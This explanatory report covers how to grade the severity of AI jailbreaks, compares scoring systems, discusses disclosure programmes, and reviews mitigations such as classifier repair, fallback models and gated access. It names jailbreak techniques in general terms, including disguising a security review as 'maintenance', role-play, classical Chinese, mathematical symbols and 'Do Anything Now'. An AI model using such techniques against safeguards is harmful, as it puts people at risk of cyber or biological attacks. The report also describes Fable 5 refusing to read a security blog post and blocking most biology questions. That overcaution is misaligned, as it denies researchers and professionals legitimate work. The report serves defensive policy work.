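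The calculations below use illustrative values, not Anthropic's own cut-offs. Capability gain runs from 0 to 4, as in the draft, and each other axis from 0 to 2. A total of 1 to 3 points is CJS-1, 4 to 5 is CJS-2, 6 to 7 is CJS-3, and 8 to 10 is CJS-4.

### What adding the points assumes

The underlying risks multiply together, so adding points may seem odd. Suppose 1,000 people obtain a jailbreak, 10% of them turn it into a working attack, each of those people attacks five companies, and each attack does $20,000 more damage than it would have without the model. The extra damage is 1,000 × 0.1 × 5 × $20,000, or $10 million, and doubling any of the four numbers doubles it.

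Adding the points works if they are logarithms, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original numbers. If one point stands for a doubling, twice as many attackers or targets adds one point. With levels two points wide, each level is four times as serious as the last, which fits Anthropic's description.

This requires a point to stand for about the same factor on every axis, which is hard to arrange. If a technique known to ten people leaks to 10,000, the number who know it grows a thousandfold, or about ten doublings. An axis with only a few points can't represent that at one point per doubling. The risk rises by less than a thousandfold because most of the 10,000 will never attack anyone, but it could still rise by far more than the points reflect.

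Logarithmic axes also can't represent a value of zero, since zero points means multiplying by one, so Anthropic needs a separate rule for zero capability gain. Without that rule, a public prompt that makes a model recite a textbook attack could get full marks on the other three axes, for a total of 6 and a grade of CJS-3.

Under this rule, though, a single point can change the grade by three levels. If a grader decides that the same prompt gives attackers a slight advantage and scores its capability gain as 1 instead of 0, the total is 7 and the grade rises from CJS-0 to CJS-3. Elsewhere on the illustrative scale, one point moves a jailbreak by at most one level. Much of the disagreement over minor jailbreaks will therefore be about whether a small capability gain is really zero.

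Older security scores multiply their factors explicitly. The *CVSS v3.1 Risk Calculator* uses an earlier version of CVSS, the severity score for software flaws on which Anthropic modelled CJS. It calculates exploitability as 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI, where the letters stand for the attacker's route in, the complexity of the attack, the privileges it requires and whether a user has to do something. If an attack needs high privileges instead of low ones, PR can fall from 0.62 to 0.27, which cuts exploitability by more than half. MITRE's *CWSS v1.0*, a score for software weaknesses, multiplies three subscores, so a zero in any of them makes the whole score zero. Under CJS, only capability gain can reduce the whole score to zero, so a secret jailbreak still gets a grade. This is sensible because secrets can leak.

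Very different jailbreaks can also have the same total. For example, a confidential technique that takes some skill and produces an expert-level attack on a single unknown flaw might score 4 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 5. A public prompt that gives slight help with several tasks might score 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 5. Both are CJS-2, but the first calls for warning the owner of the flawed software, while the second is mainly a problem for the developer's filters. On the illustrative scale, 22 of the 108 score combinations that include some capability gain total 5.

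The security company Irregular has the same problem with its score for the difficulty of cyber challenges. *Introducing SOLVE+* warns that the single score "may be misleading" because challenges with similar totals can require very different abilities, and it recommends looking at the individual scores. A jailbreak's grade should likewise come with its four axis scores, much as security advisories often list the individual CVSS values next to the total.

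### When to score again

Capability gain and discoverability can change even if the jailbroken model stays the same. Publishing a jailbreak raises its discoverability, and better public tools lower its capability gain, as they did for Log4Shell.

A jailbreak's capability gain can shrink within months. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that by September 2026, five months after the first Mythos model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI could also build complete exploits by itself. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in Anthropic's simulated tests, and anyone can download its weights. An attacker who wants help building exploits may therefore no longer need to jailbreak Fable 5.

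Here is how that could affect an imaginary Fable 5 jailbreak that helps experts build complete attacks:

| Date in 2026 | What has changed | Gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Total | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | A trusted researcher reports it in confidence | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 | CJS-3 |
| August | Somebody posts the technique online | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 | CJS-4 |
| October | GLM-5.3 can do most of the same work | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | CJS-2 |

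The jailbreak works the same way in all three rows. The October grade is lower only because attackers could use GLM-5.3 instead. A grader who thought GLM-5.3 could do all of the work equally well would set the gain to zero and the grade to CJS-0.

A repair is another reason to score again. If a new classifier blocks most attempts, attackers need more retries or more skill, so ease of weaponization should fall. But if a slightly reworded prompt still works every time, that score may hardly fall at all. The rule against lowering a grade applies only to one calculation at one date, so a later grade can be lower. Anthropic's own Log4Shell example drops to zero.

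Anthropic's criteria for discoverability can give the same technique two conflicting scores. A technique scores zero if it takes months of specialist work "and/or" a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. It gets the full score if it is so easy to find that it might as well be public. A trivial rewording that a researcher reports in confidence meets both descriptions. The researcher's promise of confidentiality stops them from spreading the technique, but someone else could still find it the same day.

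It would be safer to score how hard the technique is to find and treat confidentiality as temporary. Search costs would suit a logarithmic axis. At one point per tenfold increase, the $58 average that FAR.AI reported for Grok 4.5 and the $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro would be about 0.7 points apart. The lower bound of $14,000 for Fable 5 would be another 1.7 points higher. These costs describe whole models, but a tester could estimate the cost of finding one technique in the same way, or use hours of expert work instead.

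### Scoring the Amazon finding

Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 is a good test of the scale because the main dispute in June was over its severity. Suppose two careful graders score it as of June 12, using the facts made public since then and the same illustrative points.

| Axis | A grader who thinks it minor | A grader who thinks it more serious |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0: weaker models reproduced the results | 1: the tests don't rule out a small advantage in speed or reliability |
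| Breadth | 1: several vulnerabilities, but few kinds of task | 1: the same |
| Ease of weaponization | 1: the researchers needed several manual steps | 2: the prompts themselves took little skill |
| Discoverability | 0: Amazon had reported it privately | 2: presenting a security review as maintenance is an obvious thing to try |
| Result | CJS-0, because scoring stops at zero gain | Total of 6, or CJS-3 |

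The first grader has strong evidence on capability gain from Anthropic's tests on weaker models. But Anthropic didn't publish the number of attempts, so the second grader can reply that Fable 5 might still save an attacker some work by succeeding more often.

They agree on breadth because the public facts leave less room for disagreement. The technique worked on more than one vulnerability, so it doesn't get a zero. But the accounts describe only finding flaws and, in one case, demonstrating an exploit, so neither grader has evidence that the technique would help with stealing data or writing malware. A third grader might still give 2, because the draft also counts targets toward breadth and the same wording could work on almost any codebase.

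The graders disagree about whether the manual steps belong under ease of weaponization or capability gain. Turning the model's output into test scripts takes programming and security knowledge, not skill with AI models. If ease depends only on skill with AI models, this work should lower the score for capability gain but not the one for ease. But Anthropic also gives higher scores for ease where "the model does more of the work", which supports the first grader. If both axes lose a point for the same manual work, that work lowers the total twice.

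Even if the first grader agreed to a capability gain of 1, the total would be 3 and the grade CJS-1. So the disagreements about ease and discoverability alone account for a two-level difference in the grade.

An official who shares the government's concerns might score what the technique could have reached, not only what Amazon's researchers got out of it. If asking for "maintenance" also unlocked the ability to find flaws that no other model can find, the capability gain could be 4, which would bring the total to 9, or CJS-4. Amazon's researchers did not test whether it did, so a careful grader shouldn't assume either answer.

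Testers could settle much of this by collecting recently discovered flaws that weaker models consistently miss, removing any public information about them from the test, and checking whether Fable 5 finds them with the Amazon technique. If it does, the gain is well above zero. If it repeatedly fails on flaws that the same model finds without safeguards, the jailbreak probably reaches only the safety margin. The two sides can use the scale to identify which number they disagree about, but it can't replace this test.

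Anyone scoring the finding today would have to change at least two inputs. Moussouris has published an account of the method, which raises the discoverability score that the first grader gave. Anthropic's repair has also made the technique much harder to use.

### What CVSS, JEF and AIVSS count

CVSS separates facts that CJS adds together. FIRST maintains CVSS, and its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* specification divides the measurements into four groups. Base metrics describe properties of the flaw that stay the same over time and across users. Threat metrics change over time, environmental metrics depend on the user's own systems, and supplemental metrics provide further information. The score ranges from 0 to 10.

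If nobody fills in the threat and environmental metrics, CVSS uses the values that give the highest severity. CJS, by contrast, gives a confidential jailbreak the lowest possible discoverability score until there is evidence of a leak. When information is missing, CVSS is therefore more likely to overstate the danger and CJS to understate it.

CJS also has no equivalent of the environmental metrics. Resilient Cyber points out that jailbreaking a customer service chatbot is very different from jailbreaking a model that can change a company's live systems, even if the technique is identical. CJS measures what the model can help an attacker do, so a company that has connected the model to its own systems has to add the risk from that connection itself. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* strongly recommends such additions to CVSS, but according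 to Resilient Cyber, most organisations never make them and rely on the base score alone.

The Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF) from 0DIN measures how far a technique spreads. Its formula gives a score from 0 to 10:

JEF = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

BV is the share of tested vendors whose models the technique affects, and BM is the share of tested models it affects. RT (retargetability) is the share of subjects it works on, and FD (fidelity) is the average quality of the answers. In 0DIN's example, a technique scores 6.95 if it affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects, and has 80% fidelity.

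JEF has no term for uplift. One of its five standard tests is whether the model reproduces text from the first Harry Potter book, and the formula gives that subject the same weight as anthrax. The other three cover a nerve agent and two illegal drugs, so none covers cyberattacks. With 0DIN's caps of five vendors and 31 models, a cyber jailbreak that works on one model from one vendor and can't be redirected to other subjects could score at most about 3.5, even if it let attackers shut down a power grid.

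JEF adds its terms without logarithms, so a weak result on one term lowers the score by no more than that term's share. A technique that worked on every vendor, model and subject but gave answers with 10% fidelity would still score 7.3, unless the tester counted such poor answers as failures. For bounty submissions, 0DIN avoids this problem by requiring scores of at least 70% or 80% on its standard tests. JEF covers transfer, which CJS leaves out, and is useful for deciding which technique the whole industry should hear about first, but it is a poor way to judge whether one model has become dangerous.

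AIVSS, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, comes from the security organisation OWASP. Resilient Cyber, whose author is a founding member of the project, describes version 0.8. AIVSS covers AI vulnerabilities in general, including poisoned training data and misaligned agents, and starts with the risks of AI agents, so it better suits a company that wants to know what might happen if somebody hijacks its agent. A developer deciding whether a jailbreak gives the public a new way to attack others needs a comparison with existing tools, which CJS is built around.

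The Frontier Model Forum's proposal is closer to CJS. Ferreira reported on November 10 that it grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and how easy they are to deploy, which seem similar to the first three CJS axes. It is unclear whether the proposal formally replaces CJS or builds on it, or how it treats secret techniques. Anthropic had called CJS an early draft and was already working on it with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so a joint version would be a natural next step.

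The Forum's other members are OpenAI and Meta, according to June testimony by its executive director, Meserole (2026). If all six companies used the same scale, their "high" grades would be easier to compare. But Meserole's list did not include Zhipu or the developer of Grok, the cheapest model to break in FAR.AI's tests.

### A scale for biological or chemical misuse

CJS covers only cyber, but a single jailbreak can work in several fields. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) cites "Do Anything Now", a text that early ChatGPT users could add to almost any restricted request, whether about hacking or chemical threats. Such a jailbreak needs a separate grade for each field, because it might give an attacker no extra help with hacking but a great deal with biology.

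Existing scores for dangerous answers in these fields can show that an answer is specific, but a grader also needs to know whether it goes beyond what an attacker could already find. *FORTRESS* (2025), a benchmark that includes chemical and biological requests, uses expert-written checklists to give answers a risk score from 0 to 100. JEF's tests for anthrax and the nerve agent also check for particular details. An answer can score high for detail and still have a capability gain of zero, as with the chemical plans in Amazon's study.

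The capability axis would need different steps for biology. Anthropic reserves its top score for jailbreaks that produce expert-level work or greatly speed up experts, which makes sense if skilled hackers cause the worst cyber damage. In biology, one of the main fears is that a model will give dangerous abilities to many people who lack them. A jailbreak that is useless to a virologist but takes a biology student most of the way to a weapon should score near the top.

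It would also make more sense to measure breadth by counting how many steps of one weapon's production the jailbreak covers, and to mark the steps an attacker couldn't complete without it. In CJS, a technique that works on a single software vulnerability scores zero, partly because the software's owner can patch it. But one that works for a single pathogen might be catastrophic, and publishing the recipe would not produce a vaccine the way disclosing a flaw often produces a patch.

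For biology, ease of weaponization would have to include physical work. An attacker can run malicious code as soon as a model has written it, but a biological protocol still requires materials, equipment and practical skill, and few novices in the laboratory trial succeeded even with AI. The prompting skill that CJS measures would be a small part of the difficulty, so a scale for biology would probably need separate scores for getting the protocol and for carrying it out.

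The scale would also need an axis for consequences. CJS mentions severe consequences in its top score for capability gain, and otherwise relies on graders to raise the level when one output is especially dangerous. In biology and chemistry, the harm from a successful attack could range from one poisoned person to a pandemic. A few points of capability gain can't cover that range, and relying on judgement would leave the largest factor in the calculation unscored.

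Graders would also be less certain of their biological scores. They can test attack code within minutes by running it on an isolated computer, but they can't responsibly test a weapon recipe by making the weapon. They have to rely on expert opinion and slow trials with harmless substitutes, so the biological grade for an urgent report might have to be a range, such as 2 to 4.

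## Reporting a jailbreak and checking the developer's grade

The person who grades a jailbreak usually works for the developer whose safeguards failed. If an outsider found the jailbreak, the report has to reach the right team before anyone can grade or fix it. As recently as August 2024, no tech company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Some developers now have such programmes, but only for some kinds of harm.

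### Where to send a report

Suppose a researcher finds a technique that gets Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini to help with both hacking and biological weapons. She might first try the developers' public security bounties. OpenAI pays up to $172,000 for an exceptional flaw (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*), more than three times its reward for a universal biological jailbreak.

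Security bounties are for software flaws, such as a bug that exposes other people's accounts. Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from its public bounty and gives an email address for reporting them. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a second public bounty for safety problems, but excluded jailbreaks from that too and referred researchers to its occasional private campaigns.

Three programmes at these two companies do accept jailbreak reports. Two of them require the finder to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids discussing the work.

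| Programme | Who can submit | Reward | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | None | No NDA; the finder agrees the timing of publication with Anthropic |
| Anthropic, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | Up to $25,000 in 2025 | NDA that covers even repaired jailbreaks unless Anthropic consents |
| OpenAI, biological jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak | NDA; for GPT-5.5 it covered prompts, answers, findings and communications |

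Anthropic opened the cyber programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws, after Fable 5 returned in July. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that its terms explicitly allow finders to tell other affected developers. The biology bounties don't clearly allow this, so if our researcher submits the technique to one of them first, she may no longer be free to warn Google about it.

This seems inconsistent with Anthropic's general advice. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) asks anyone who finds a vulnerability in several AI services to report it to each of them. Anthropic also promises not to take legal action against researchers who follow the policy. But the policy excludes adversarial testing of models, so it is unclear whether that promise would protect someone who had been looking for jailbreaks.

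Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere safe to disclose a biological jailbreak. That seems too strong for Anthropic, which accepts jailbreak reports by email and in 2025 also had a public form for universal biological jailbreaks, described in Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting*. Still, neither channel guarantees the researcher a reward, a repair date or an explanation of the grade.

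The other large developers offer less. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, exclude jailbreaks from whatever disclosure programmes they have. A Gemini user can mark an answer as unsafe or file a legal complaint, but neither option lets them describe how they got the answer. SpaceXAI provides an email address, which Barton-Cooper used in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence of step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

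### Why developers restrict reports

Google argues that problems like jailbreaks take long-term work by people from several disciplines, so a disclosure programme is the wrong way to handle them. OpenAI's safety bounty occasionally makes exceptions for flaws that lead directly to harm, but only if there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic's quick repair of the Amazon technique supports their claim, although it did nothing to stop people from finding unrelated techniques.

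An open programme would also attract trivial reports. OpenAI's examples are getting a model to be rude and getting it to repeat something a search engine would find. Anthropic (2025) said it kept its bounty invite-only so that it could give participants timely feedback. Software companies already struggle with the volume of reports. At a forum in July, the CVE Program (2026), which catalogues publicly known software flaws, heard that AI tools were producing more reports for staff to check and fix.

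The case for secrecy is stronger than the case for excluding jailbreaks. If our researcher posted her technique before the developers blocked it, someone could use it the same day. Any weapon instructions she posted would stay dangerous even after the developers blocked the technique, whereas software owners can patch a published flaw. That may partly explain why the biology bounties are closed and the cyber programme is open. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference, because Anthropic opened the cyber programme soon after a cyber jailbreak led to the suspension of Fable 5.

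The prompts and answers are dangerous, which is a good reason to keep them secret. But that doesn't justify requiring a finder to get permission to say that a jailbreak existed after the developer has fixed it, or stopping her from warning another developer whose model has the same weakness.

Strict terms can also drive finders away. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a potential participant in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty who thought an NDA was too much to ask. They also cite Anthropic's warning that a malicious finder might sell a jailbreak on the black market if there are no legitimate, well-paid programmes.

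### How coordinated disclosure works for software

After years of argument about when to publish flaws, security researchers and software companies settled on coordinated disclosure. The finder first tells those who can fix the flaw, then publishes after an agreed delay, called an embargo. Anthropic follows this practice when it finds flaws in other people's software. It aims to publish the details after 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for others, or once a patch is out.

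When a flaw affects several companies, the finder can report it to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has handled such reports since 1988. No single company can then suppress the finding indefinitely. CERT/CC staff review the report, contact the affected companies privately and coordinate the repairs. Once the fixes are out, the staff publish an advisory telling users what to update.

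The AI biology bounties have no such end date. Anthropic's policy for software flaws is more open, but a finder must still wait for written confirmation before publishing, and the policy sets no deadline for that confirmation. Moussouris, who helped establish coordinated disclosure and later reviewed the Amazon report, asks in Barton-Cooper and Gleave's article why anyone would sign an NDA just to tell an organisation what is wrong with it.

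### Where jailbreaks differ from software flaws

When several products contain the same faulty code, their makers can often search for it, but nobody can look up which models are vulnerable to a jailbreak. Each developer has to test the jailbreak, so more people learn a working technique during the embargo. The finder also has a lot of paperwork. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

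A shared embargo also has to allow for the slowest developer. Suppose six developers each have a 90% chance of finishing a repair within 45 days. If their chances are independent, the chance that all six finish in time is only 53%. Extending the embargo gives the last developer more time, but it also gives attackers longer to find the technique.

It is also harder to tell when a jailbreak is fixed, because a new classifier may block the reported prompt but miss a slightly different one. Somebody should therefore test variations of the technique before publication. The original finder is well placed to do this because she knows which changes she has already tried. Publication still needs a deadline, or the developer could postpone it for as long as any variation works.

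Publishing the details of a jailbreak is less useful than publishing the details of a software flaw. Many software users have to install a patch themselves, so they need to know that a flaw exists and how serious it is. A developer that hosts its own model can update the safeguards for everyone at once. Ordinary users gain little from seeing the prompt, while an attacker gets a method to try on other models. A public notice could instead list the affected models, the severity grade and the dates of the report and repair. Other developers would get the prompt privately.

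### When developers grade their own failures

A developer has several reasons to prefer a low grade. A high one can damage its reputation or prompt the government to intervene, as happened to Anthropic in June. In a bounty program, the grade can also determine the reward, and OpenAI decides case by case whether to pay anything for a partial success. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that a record showing the company knew about a danger could later help people who sue it.

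The CJS draft helps by making the grading criteria public, but it also gives developers another reason to keep finders quiet. Confidentiality lowers the discoverability score, so a developer can get a better grade by having the finder sign an NDA.

This doesn't prove that developers grade jailbreaks too low. When Anthropic called the Amazon finding minor, it published supporting tests on weaker models. In Gleave's experience at FAR.AI, developers listen to its findings but dispute their severity and decide for themselves when to update their safeguards. Some of those disputes may be reasonable, but outsiders can't judge them because many of the people who know enough to disagree with the developers have promised not to talk.

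Barton-Cooper and Gleave aren't neutral either. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself, and FAR.AI tests models for developers and governments. Both could benefit from a system that gave outside testers more influence.

### An appeal and a clearinghouse

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed that each developer publish a rubric detailed enough for an expert in the field to apply. A finder who disagreed with the developer's grade could appeal to an independent expert. The developer could overrule the expert, but only with approval from its leadership, and it would have to include these cases in published statistics.

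OpenAI might give our researcher's jailbreak a low grade because the biological answers contain errors, while she thinks a trained biologist would easily spot and correct them. An independent biologist could settle this by reading the answers in confidence. If the statistics showed that OpenAI often overruled such experts, outsiders would have reason to doubt its grades, even though they couldn't see the jailbreaks.

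The article also calls for NDAs that keep harmful answers and full prompts confidential but let finders describe their work in general terms once the jailbreak is fixed or a set time has passed. Finders would be free to tell governments and other affected developers about the jailbreak. Bounties would run all year and cover both cyber and weapons of mass destruction. Developers would regularly share data on jailbreaks and how to block them.

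In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would do for jailbreaks what CERT/CC does for software. A finder would pass an identity check and submit the jailbreak once. Staff would grade it with help from outside specialists, then notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After the embargo, the finder could publish and receive a reward funded by the developers. The clearinghouse would publish figures on how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long they took to fix.

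This would spare our researcher from dealing with three companies under three sets of rules. But it would also put working jailbreaks for several leading models in one place, so a single break-in could expose them all. And if the developers paid for it, they might gain influence over its grades.

An appeal would be easier to set up, since a single developer could start offering one right away. But it wouldn't help a finder whose report the developer ignores, as SpaceXAI apparently did with Barton-Cooper's. Appeals also take time, so in an urgent case the developer should repair the safeguards before arguing about the grade.

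### What exists and how much people use it

FLARE-AI, a free, open-source reporting tool, already provides part of a clearinghouse. Before building it, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems (*FLARE-AI*, 2026) and found little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors. Only the forms from CERT/CC and Google's bounty asked whether the finder had already published the flaw or was about to, which a grader needs to know to score discoverability.

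FLARE-AI asks the finder at least six questions, produces a standard report that other computer systems can read, and suggests who should receive it. The finder can send the report to several organisations at once or just download it. Longpre and colleagues designed the tool not to store reports centrally, which reduces the risk of someone stealing a whole collection. One possible recipient is CERT/CC. Its experts review the report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

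The tool was still a demonstration when it came out on July 1, and it could deliver reports to only a few organisations. Security researchers had tested prototypes by reporting real flaws they had found earlier, and their feedback led to changes in the form. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs. The tool leaves the recipient to grade the jailbreak.

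Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* describes a pilot in which AI companies would tell each other about significant risks and how to reduce them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the Frontier Model Forum has brokered an information-sharing agreement among its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use the agreement. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether a jailbreak reported to one company usually reaches the others.

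There is better evidence that developers act on reports from government testers. OpenAI, for example, blocked the jailbreaks that the UK's AI Security Institute had found before GPT-5.6's release. Testers at the institute or at CAISI can also judge a jailbreak's severity for themselves by trying it, if they know about it. Anthropic has promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks, but it decides which ones are significant, apart from any legal duty to report incidents.

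## The available restrictions, from a filter update to withdrawal

Responses to a jailbreak differ in how quickly a developer can start them, how easily the developer can undo them, and which attackers they stop.

### Repairing the classifier

To repair a classifier, the developer collects examples of the jailbreak, generates many variants and retrains the classifier to block them. The training set also needs harmless requests written in the same style. If every role-play in the training data is harmful, the classifier may learn to block all role-play.

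Some of the best evidence on repairs comes from Sangfor, a Chinese security company whose classifier screens AI traffic for businesses. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the largely automatic repair system that Sangfor has used since April. Staff first confirm that a jailbreak technique is new and collect at least 30 examples of it. Language models then work out the technique's rules for disguising requests and apply them to ordinary requests, producing about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. The system retrains the classifier on all the examples it got wrong or scored with low confidence, plus some easier ones.

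A repair takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. Sangfor's staff used to need 40 to 90 hours. Release review can add to both figures.

The team tested each repair on customer traffic kept out of training and on a published attack of the same type. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and fall when a classifier misses harmful requests or blocks harmless ones.

| Jailbreak technique | Customer traffic, before and after repair | Published attack, before and after repair |
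|---|---|---|
| Rewriting requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 → 96.7 | 74.8 → 94.0 |
| Role-play | 87.3 → 98.4 | 88.6 → 98.0 |
| Mathematical symbols | 68.7 → 97.0 | 77.3 → 92.4 |

A few dozen examples were enough to block other versions of the same technique, including versions from outside the company. But the repairs did little against unrelated techniques. After the classical Chinese repair, the score for mathematical symbols fell from 58.0 to 57.4.

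The repairs also reduced false alarms. The original classifier blocked 67% of the harmless role-play requests in the test, and the repaired one blocked 1.7%. The false alarm rate also depended on the choice of training examples. For a new category of harmful requests about gambling, the classifier blocked 8.8% of harmless requests when trained only on difficult examples and 1.5% when the team added easier ones.

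Sangfor's system repaired 14 of the 15 gaps it worked on between April and June. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, in which the models that generate the variants were also weak. The system handles only single requests and single exchanges, so the study provides little evidence about jailbreaks that develop over a long conversation. Because the test sets were fixed, they also don't cover adaptive attacks.

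Any developer can copy the basic test. It should keep whole types of variation out of training, because a random split would put near-copies of the same prompt in both the training and test sets. It should also rerun old jailbreaks, since a fix can make one work again. Sangfor releases an update automatically only if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one. It retrains from the same base model each time, so it can replace a bad update with the previous version.

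The developer also has to measure the rise in wrongly blocked requests on ordinary traffic. If a service handles a million harmless coding requests a day, a rise of half a percentage point means 5,000 more are wrongly blocked each day.

### Tightening the filter and loosening it again

A developer that doesn't yet understand a jailbreak well enough to fix it can lower the danger score at which its classifier blocks requests. This can take effect quickly because it needs no new training data. It helps against attackers whose requests look slightly suspicious, but a technique that makes any request look innocent may still work.

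Anthropic restricted biology much more broadly, launching Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because its tests suggested the model could give an attacker abilities unavailable elsewhere. Anthropic says waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the launch by weeks or months.

Loosening the filter took several weeks. Staff rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained it. They also had to check that it still blocked dangerous research. Because of the August update, Fable 5 passed about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. People can now ask Fable 5 about symptoms or lab results, but it still doesn't handle virology, toxicology or molecular design, so professional drug developers can't rely on it.

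Security staff had similar trouble with the cyber filter. According to SC Media, Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, complained that Fable 5 refused even to read a blog post that touched on security. Another researcher triggered the safeguards by asking for secure code.

According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the next version's cyber safeguards interrupt programmers about 60% less often. This is partly because Anthropic now lets the public model look for vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. A drop in blocked requests therefore doesn't necessarily mean a classifier has become more accurate.

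### Falling back to a weaker model

Passing a blocked request to a weaker model is less restrictive than refusing it. Fable 5 sends cyber requests to Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Opus 5. More than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no such switch, according to early Anthropic data reproduced in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*.

The other sessions are concentrated in a few professions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes a test that counted Fable 5's blocked answers as failures. Its score on graduate-level science questions fell from 93.2% to 55.6%, and its rank from second to 94th. With a fallback model, users at least get an answer. On a benchmark of agentic tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 completed itself and 17.6% for those its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, though the two sets may not have been equally hard.

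A fallback protects against an attacker only if the second model lacks the dangerous ability. Anthropic says Opus 5 lacks it in biology, but in the case of the Amazon jailbreak, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities. The developer therefore has to test the fallback model on the reported tasks too, and repeat the tests whenever it switches to a stronger fallback.

### Account bans and data retention

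A developer can ban an account as soon as it detects misuse, but by then the attacker may already have the answer. To make replacement accounts harder to get, Anthropic requires a phone number that can receive texts and isn't internet-based. This doesn't stop organised groups. Anthropic says that people who train other models on its models' answers to copy their abilities often use thousands of fake accounts.

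Bans can also affect innocent people. If a criminal uses a hospital's stolen login details, banning the hospital's account stops the criminal but cuts off the staff as well. Cancelling the stolen login details is better if the developer can identify them. People who think Anthropic has banned them by mistake can appeal through a form.

A developer has to keep records to find misuse spread over several sessions or accounts. For example, someone might use one account to find a flaw, another to write the exploit and a third to hide the intrusion. Each conversation might look like ordinary security work unless it is read with the others. A developer that starts keeping records only after it learns of a jailbreak can't check who used the technique the week before. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies Fable 5's 30-day retention rule to all Fable and Mythos models, including version 5.2.

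Retention is a burden for customers with confidential data, such as law firms and drug companies. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise in which the records stay in cloud storage that the customer controls. Automated systems still look for patterns of misuse, but they send warnings to the customer's own staff. These warnings are useful if an outsider has stolen the company's credentials, but less so if the staff who receive them are misusing the model. Until the system is ready, Anthropic exempts some customers from the retention requirement for the Fable models.

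### Gating

The wording of a request doesn't show who is asking, so a developer can use gating for work such as penetration tests, in which a client pays someone to break into its systems. The developer checks each user's identity and occupation, then loosens the safeguards for those it approves.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* describes such a programme, which began with an earlier model. By April 2026, OpenAI was focusing less on limiting what its models could do and more on verifying who used their most sensitive abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak. Anthropic's equivalent, described in its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), has had three tiers since October.

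| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Some of the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business check; decision usually due in two days |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | At most 75 users; background checks; evidence of security work |
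| Anthropic Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations | At most 25 users; review with the US government |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Adults and organisations | Identity check and a physical security key for individuals |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Advanced authorised security assessments | Organisations | Separate approval for the GPT-6 Cyber model |

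The administrator who wanted to list a small firm's servers could apply for Defense Access with a passport and a description of the work. Without a recognised accreditation or similar proof, a small company that sells penetration tests needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about its services, and a recent report, contract or client reference.

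These documents can show that an applicant does legitimate security work, but they can't show that every later request will be part of that work. Both companies therefore keep some safeguards for approved users. Anthropic prohibits extortion and the mass destruction of data in every tier, and OpenAI forbids users from passing their access on to customers. Daybreak Blue also doesn't reduce refusals on OpenAI's strongest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol.

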